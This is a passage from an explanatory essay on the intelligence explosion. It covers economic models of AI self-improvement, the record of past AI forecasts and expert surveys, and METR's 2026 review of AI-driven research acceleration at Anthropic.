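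λ and β also may not stay constant. Ideas might be easy to find for ten doublings and very hard to find after that. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that AI might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving at a broad range of useful work. An explosion in that narrow ability would not be the intelligence explosion Good described.

### Estimates for AI research

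We can't infer λ and β for AI research from chips or the whole economy, so economists have tried to estimate the strength of the loop directly. In November 2026 Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?". Smith reports that they found AI progress has accelerated, but each unit has cost more than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

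Their result is evidence against Solomonoff's assumption that each step takes the same amount of work. But as the chip data show, ideas can get harder to find while λ remains well above β, so the important question is how quickly the difficulty grows. The price of progress is an imperfect measure of that difficulty. AI companies spend heavily on computing power, so a rising price may partly reflect a shortage of chips, which could stop an explosion just as effectively as ideas becoming harder to find.

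Wu describes AI progress as a network of feedback loops. The strength of a loop is the product of its *elasticities*, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. If a 1 per cent improvement in AI raised research output by 0.5 per cent, for instance, and 1 per cent more research output improved AI by 0.8 per cent, the product would be 0.4. Each improvement would then lead to another less than half its size, and the process would die out. Her rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are currently too weak to sustain an acceleration but are getting stronger.

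Naam reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. He calculates that the loop is only a tenth to a fifth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. At that strength, an initial improvement produces a chain of smaller ones that together add 11 to 25 per cent to the original gain. That is useful to an AI company but very far from an explosion. Naam warns that his numbers depend on poor data and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

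Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less pessimistic about the prospects for an explosion. He models one driven by software alone, with computing power and human labour fixed, and separates two ways AI can speed up research. Greater capability lets it take over more tasks, while greater efficiency lets it do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it already performs. In his model both must improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other because either can become a bottleneck. Very efficient AI still can't help with tasks it is unable to do, and very capable AI can't do much if every task needs a lot of scarce computing power.

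Tadepalli estimates from recent data that capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency may or may not be. He ran the model many times with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. That figure can't be more reliable than the model, the data and his assumptions.

Tadepalli's result can be true even if Wu and Naam are right about the present. People still do much of AI research, so a 10% improvement in AI increases total research effort by less than 10%. As AI takes over more tasks, R comes closer to being proportional to A, and a loop that is too weak today could become self-sustaining. But it might remain too weak even after full automation if new ideas quickly become harder to find or experiments need too much computing power.

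A shortage of public data limits all these estimates. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than any other factor. AI companies hold much of the information that would narrow the range of estimates, and Wu has listed measurements that they could make and feasibly publish.

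## How past predictions and expert surveys have fared

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer would fool a judge 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. No program could do that in 2000. People have since published many dates for human-level AI, and enough of those dates have passed to judge the forecasters' accuracy. Sceptics can be judged too, because some of them predicted what machines would still be unable to do by a given date. Adams and von Foerster took their expired dates from formulas, but most people who predict when AI will arrive rely on their own judgement.

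### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, taken from a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. To compare the dates, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a predictor gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year. He had to guess in some cases, because "within thirty years" could mean a range or a final date.

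The predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart, so most of the predictors must be badly wrong, no matter when it arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular belief that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. A closer match would have supported the critics who compare the singularity to religion.

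The other belief is that human-level AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to seem important but too far off to check during the predictor's career. The predictions fit this belief better than the first. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34 per cent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). They called the expert figure weak evidence for the belief.

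Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their waiting times looked much like those of the rest. This is weaker evidence against the remaining predictions than it seems, although it worried Armstrong and Sotala. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had to be wrong, however good its reasoning. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, someone who has said "in twenty years" every year since 1950 will have been wrong 65 times before being right in 2015.

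Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts give similar dates, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column about how each predictor arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" seems to have meant an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were in both groups because they gave reasons for some predictions but not others. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

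Armstrong then sorted the predictors by occupation. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results:

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but the groups seem to differ. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. They may know more about the subject, or people who already think AGI is near may be more likely to work on it. The table can't show which explanation is right, and surveys have the same problem.

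### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil is easier to grade than most forecasters because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains more than a hundred forecasts for 2009 and about as many for 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of the forecasts for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning only a few years late, for a total of 86 per cent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had claimed earlier that year that 102 of 108 forecasts from the same book were correct, or 94 per cent.

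Other graders were much less generous. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had nine volunteers grade 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, while a separate group graded them through a website called Youtopia. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the result of a similar exercise he later organised for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The programmer Dan Luu graded 59 of Kurzweil's forecasts, taken from a list on Wikipedia, as part of a review of several well-known futurists.

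| Grader | Forecasts | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 for various years | 7% | 93% |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one forecast. Kurzweil counted 108 forecasts for 2009, and later 147, in a book where Armstrong counted 172. For instance, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives a failed forecast a score of 50 per cent, and asked why the halves counted as two predictions.

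Graders also disagree about what a prediction's wording means. Kurzweil says his forecast that personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009 came true, because people carried phones in their shirt pockets, wore iPods as pins and had computers in their hearing aids. But John Rennie, writing in IEEE Spectrum, quotes the rest of the sentence, which gives "wristwatches, rings, earrings, and other body ornaments" as examples. Few people wore computers like these in 2009, and a phone carried in a pocket is not embedded in clothing.

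Kurzweil counts any computerised device that serves one person as a "personal computer", and objects to critics who use a narrower meaning. Yet he defends another forecast, about displays that project images onto the eye, by noting that he never said they would be common. Rennie complains that Kurzweil relies on exact wording only when it helps him.

The score for the forecast about clothing and jewelry depends on how it is graded. Kurzweil gives himself one out of one. Grading its two halves separately would give him one out of two, since computers did come in many shapes and sizes, and requiring the whole sentence to be right would give him zero. On an ordinary reading, the forecast was wrong for 2009, though it is closer to the truth now that many people wear smartwatches.

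A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because the statements were specific and could have been wrong in many ways. Luu replies that the forecasts Kurzweil got right were mostly safe ones, for example that there would be no giant economic collapse. The only person with a perfect score in Luu's review is the economist Bryan Caplan, who mainly bets against other people's wild predictions. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called the record of earlier futurists "fine", with Isaac Asimov right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time. Luu objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of the count instead of counting them as wrong.

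Luu also points out that Armstrong's figures are shares of all the grades volunteers gave, and volunteers could skip statements, so the figures aren't shares of forecasts that came true. When Luu averaged the grades for each of the 105 statements about 2019, only three rounded to "true". The correction is fair, but averaging pulls results towards the middle, because a few dissenters can keep a statement from rounding to "true". It also reduces the clearly false forecasts, from 52 per cent of the grades to 32 of the 105 statements. Neither method brings Kurzweil near 86 per cent.

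For the singularity, the way Kurzweil's forecasts go wrong matters more than the share that come true. If they tend to come true ten years late, his date of 2045 becomes 2055. If the world changes at half the speed he expects, the forty years from 2005 to 2045 become eighty, and the date becomes 2085. Graders could begin to distinguish these two errors by checking his forecasts for 2019 again in 2029 and 2039. Kurzweil has postponed some of his dates. Luu notes that in 2001 he expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year every year by 2011, and that by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. He has not moved his dates for human-level AI and the singularity.

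Kurzweil's errors were also unevenly spread. All the volunteers judged five of the statements about 2019 false, and all five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller seems to be in the room. A reader of Armstrong's results commented that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, including speech recognition and translation. This is one person's impression, but it contrasts with Allen and Greaves's expectation that software would be the obstacle.

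### Vinge's window and AI 2027

Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and he has until the end of 2030 to be right about the rest. Armstrong's midpoint rule would reduce the range to the single year 2017 and count the prediction as a failure before the range has ended. A 25-year range is easier to hit than a single date, so Vinge would deserve less credit for being right.

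Newer forecasts can be checked sooner. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group later compared its forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as forecast. It has since said that the figure is "more like 75%".

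A slower pace delays the scenario but doesn't refute it. In *AI 2027*, an AI system surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in March 2028. At 75 per cent, it would take about 31 months and happen in late 2027. This error is much smaller than most of Kurzweil's graders found, but the group graded its own predictions and looked only one year ahead. The early part of the scenario mostly continues existing trends. Sceptics reject the later part, in which AI speeds up its own development many times over, and the first year's results hardly test that part.

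### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have been right to doubt many predicted dates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI of his time would soon stall, and the funding cuts of the 1970s seemed to confirm it. He judged chess programs less well, losing to one in 1967 after ridiculing their play.

Optimists and skeptics about AI have both been wrong by decades about when computers would beat the best human players at games. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. After Deep Blue won in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

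AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a sceptical web page, acknowledges that people once considered such victories impossible. It also describes what researchers call the "AI effect", the tendency to treat an ability as a mark of intelligence only until a machine has it. This can be as evasive as Kurzweil's defence of his forecast about jewelry, but it is sometimes fair. Chess programs won without being able to do anything else, which showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. An objection to a test is stronger if a critic makes it before a machine passes. AI Myths, for example, already argues that a machine could pass Kurzweil's Turing test by being good at deceiving judges, so dismissing a pass in 2029 would be consistent with its position.

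Their description of AI is now out of date, however. They write that AI systems do one narrow task and are typically useless for any other, which is not true of current language models. They also say that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, assumed they could simulate every feature of intelligence in one summer. This exaggerates an old failure, because in their proposal the organisers promised only "a significant advance" on one or more problems.

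Few sceptics make claims as easy to check as those of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. He began grading them every year in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He predicted, for example, that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, so one such robot before then would prove him wrong.

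A prediction that something won't happen by a certain date looks right every year until it happens. Someone who predicted each year from 1957 to 1997 that no computer would become chess champion that year would have been right 40 times and wrong once. Those predictions would have been 98 per cent accurate, but they would not have helped anyone who needed to know when a computer would become champion.

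Experts with moderate views have also underestimated AI recently. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts to predict AI's scores on tests. The median expert predicted a 2026 score of 14 per cent on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. AI had already scored 33 per cent on an earlier set from the same benchmark. The sets differ, so the comparison is not exact, but the institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

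### What the surveys asked

A survey can show what a group of people believe and how much they disagree, but not whether they are right. It can even misrepresent their beliefs if the people who answer aren't typical of the group or the wording of the questions affects their answers.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

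| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on the people from the AGI conferences. They were only a fifth of those Müller and Bostrom asked, but they replied at the highest rate and made up 42 per cent of the respondents. They also gave the earliest date, which fits Armstrong's finding about AGI researchers. The year 2050 would be a better summary for AI researchers in general, but it comes from a few dozen people.

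AI Impacts, where Grace works, avoided this problem by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 it received 352 replies, a response rate of 21 per cent. By 2023 it had widened the survey to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies, a rate of about 15 per cent. As with Field's survey, people who find the subject interesting may still be more likely to answer.

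These much larger samples showed how strongly the wording affects the answers. Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. The 69-year gap is far larger than most of the expert disagreements that people use these surveys to settle.

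The predicted dates also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Respondents may have been right to change their minds, but if a year of news can change a forecast by decades, the earlier forecast should have had a very wide margin of error.

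AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion, because human-level AI is not the same as a singularity. Respondents read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2016 and 2023, about half gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct, and fewer than a third called it likely. They were much more open to the idea than the AAAI panel, which dismissed it in 2009. Their answers don't support any particular date for a singularity, because they were judging what would happen after AI had taken over research, whenever that might be.

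The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition: AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the panel's answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). The year with a 50 per cent chance would be later.

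Comparing the surveys is risky because they define the milestone differently. A machine that matched a typical person at most professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's standard but could still fall well short of those used by AI Impacts and the institute. The later dates in the AI Impacts survey (2047) and the institute's (2050) may therefore not mean that expectations have slipped since Müller and Bostrom's 2040. The 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys used the same question, and the predicted date moved earlier between them.

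### Whether AI researchers are experts in forecasting

Knowing how to build AI doesn't by itself tell someone when others will build something much better. Armstrong and Sotala report that psychologists have found expert judgement reliable when experts repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI is forecasting a machine that has never existed, and may wait decades for the result. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged experts' predictions of AI dates to be poor and recommended models over expert judgement. They wrote this two years before Grace found the error in the earlier study, but the argument about feedback doesn't depend on that study.

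Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress through "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress through new insights. People can often predict grind fairly well, as when a company estimates the release date of a video game. Nobody can say when a mathematician will have the idea that solves a famous problem. A date for human-level AI based on a hardware trend is therefore only as credible as the argument that no new insight is needed. AAAI's 2025 survey showed that AI researchers disagree about whether one is needed.

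Technical knowledge can still help forecasters a great deal. Luu found that the best forecasters in his review knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the worst applied one or two big ideas to everything. He recalls that in 2012 quite a few people inside Google independently wanted the company to bet heavily on deep learning, a bet that proved right. But Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, despite his inside knowledge, was wrong when he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

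Temperament may also affect predictions. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to start the deep-learning boom, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to mood, and describes himself as "mildly depressed". He was talking about whether AI will be dangerous, but people who disagree about that may also judge the evidence about when it will arrive differently.

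AI researchers now get more feedback than they did when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, because new models come out every few months and anyone can compare their scores with earlier forecasts. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey, for example, expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. Forecasters can learn from such mistakes about the next few years of benchmark scores, but they can learn much less about an intelligence explosion, because there is no past case to study.

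The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its question about AGI to *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, most of whom are not AI specialists. Their median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The similar dates are some evidence that the experts' answer doesn't simply reflect their profession. But superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on questions that were settled within a year or two, and they read many of the same surveys and news reports as the experts.

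## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

There is no past intelligence explosion to study, but if one were beginning, the companies that build AI should see signs of it in their records. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's records for eleven weeks and reported its findings in November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because the models were helping.

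People who quote this result often confuse three claims: that AI is progressing fast, that its progress is accelerating, and that the acceleration will sustain itself. Fast progress can be steady, as Moore's law was for decades. Progress can also accelerate because of one invention and then settle at the new speed. Only a self-sustaining acceleration would be an intelligence explosion, and that claim has the least evidence.

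### Time horizons

Most AI benchmarks are poor at tracking long-run progress because models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

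In 2025 METR put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, by timing how long human experts take to do them. The shortest take a second or so, while one program for processing payments took experts almost 24 hours. METR gives a model all the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

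METR first found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By that spring, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. These results showed fast and accelerating progress, but METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its tasks are that long.

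Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar when the main problem with these systems is reliability. METR also publishes a horizon for 80 per cent success, which is much shorter. If it is a fifth as long, a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent success shrinks to about three hours at 80 per cent and, if the same curve holds, to less than five minutes at 99 per cent. The success rate required therefore greatly affects which tasks anyone should let a model do alone.

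The required success rate affects the trend less. If horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape, the 80 per cent horizon reaches any given length about nine months after the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon reaches it about two and a half years after. Nobody has measured the 99 per cent horizon, so the estimate of its delay comes entirely from the formula.

Marcus also points out that the tasks all involve software. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly. This is a strong objection to reading the graph as a forecast of general intelligence, but a weaker one to using it to study self-improvement, because much of AI research consists of writing and running software. However, the tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to check the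 answer, and researchers often have neither.

A year earlier, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised using human working time to measure a task's difficulty. Human time can be a bad guide to how hard a task is for a machine. Language models could write working programs when they still miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which a person can count in a few seconds. METR's method needs only a rough relationship between human time and difficulty for models across many tasks, but that relationship might not hold for tasks much longer than those METR has tested.

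### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI deals with worn-out benchmarks differently. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, using a method that examiners developed for comparing pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form the method assumes:

expected score on a test = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Old and new tests are on the same scale because some models have scores on both.

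With a = 1, a model 2 units above a test's difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model 4 units above it scores 98 per cent. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, here about 2.7. If the index rises in a straight line over time, those odds therefore grow exponentially. If the line bends upwards, they grow faster than exponentially.

The best public score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress has been fast but fairly steady.

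AI progress had already accelerated before that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. If that is right, the acceleration came from people inventing a better method, not from AI speeding up its own development.

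### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". It also invited METR to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results of this check, which ran from 12 August to 29 October.

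In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of the information it received. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used for training and on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, staff numbers, lines of code, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

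METR's staff thought in advance that a clear acceleration would be surprising. Ideas get harder to find, and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so some other input would have to grow a great deal for progress to accelerate. If λ = 0.7 in the equation for the returns to research, doubling the growth rate takes 2.7 times the research effort, and more if ideas have become harder to find in the meantime.

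METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index with private benchmarks added. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The later scores include those of three unreleased models, which, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, finished training between July and October.

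METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that almost every version still gave a rate about twice as fast. She considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4 times.

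| Speed-up | Who estimated it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic, August 2026 | Public risk report |
| 1.97 | METR, reviewing that report | One indicator in the private version |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Document released with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1.7 | Anthropic, before METR's report | Document released with Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, November 2026 | AECI scores, with newer unreleased models |
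| About 1.4 | Ord, replying to METR | The same scores, allowing for Mythos's size |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR, November 2026 | Overall judgement, including secret evidence |

The last estimate is a judgement about well-specified tasks, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with it, but they disagreed with each other about some of the evidence. They would not be surprised if the real figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, Anthropic would have gained less than four months of extra progress in a year, and at 3, two extra years.

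Ord's reading is reasonable for the public scores. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic did not allow it to publish. METR says that this evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. METR may well be right, but outsiders who haven't seen the evidence can't use it to choose between 1.4 and 2.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

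Anthropic kept adding computing power during the year, but METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from the simplest cause, faster growth in training compute. This may not answer Ord's objection, because a company whose total computing power grows steadily can still put an unusually large share of it into one very large model.

Before METR's report, Benjamin Todd had raised that possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A jump in size brings future abilities forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months. He thought the jump in size was a more plausible explanation of the early 2026 scores than AI making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

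Anthropic's account of Mythos supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the company interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. Anthropic admitted that it could not substantiate this publicly. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. At least some of the faster progress therefore did not come from AI speeding up its own development.

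For October 2026, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase in the speed of progress, not 80 per cent of all progress. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate, it would be moving at about 1.2 times that rate without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the 80 per cent figure is very uncertain.

METR reached the figure partly by elimination. More staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubted they could explain why it lasted so long. The timing also fits, since the scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Researchers also described AI changing how they worked. One said Anthropic was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

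None of this evidence is strong on its own. Many things change at an AI company in any given month, and ruling out other explanations works only if the investigators have thought of them all. The interviews suggest a plausible mechanism, which is that people still choose the research questions but can try far more answers. METR heard that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

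### Why a twelvefold gain can be a twofold one

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had said about six times. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

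A 12-fold gain in some of the work can produce a doubling overall. If AI makes 55 per cent of a project 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, which might be waiting for a training run to finish or deciding what to try next, the whole project goes 1/(0.45 + 0.55/12), or about 2.0, times as fast. So the polls are consistent with METR's estimate but don't confirm it, since a different share would give a very different overall speedup.

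People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a 2025 METR experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 of their own tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

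In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, people typically said that AI had made their work three times as fast but between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. Speed can increase more than value when, for instance, someone uses AI to do small jobs that were hardly worth doing before. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey was of little use as evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

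Counting code avoids relying on self-assessment. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Using this figure, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The increase in output can be much smaller than the increase in code. If, for example, 1 per cent more code raises research output by a third of 1 per cent, then eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2.

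Kwa assumed that code was still as good and as concise, line for line, as it had been before 2025. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, or if people keep code they would once have thrown away, the estimate is too high. Kwa presented the estimate as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagreed. He also said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

### What outsiders can check

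METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its broad conclusions freely, and could say that Anthropic had made cuts and which findings depended on the removed evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

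Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious reason, because a method that doubles the speed of AI research would be valuable to a competitor, and publishing it could worsen the risks that worry METR. But Anthropic, the company under examination, therefore decided what the public could read.

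METR's conclusion is still better evidence than a company's own claim. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access to models and free use of them. It has also criticised Anthropic, finding that the company's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

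That criticism concerns a real difference between the public and private versions of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning line.

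But METR's work was not an independent replication, because two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR says that much of the secret evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

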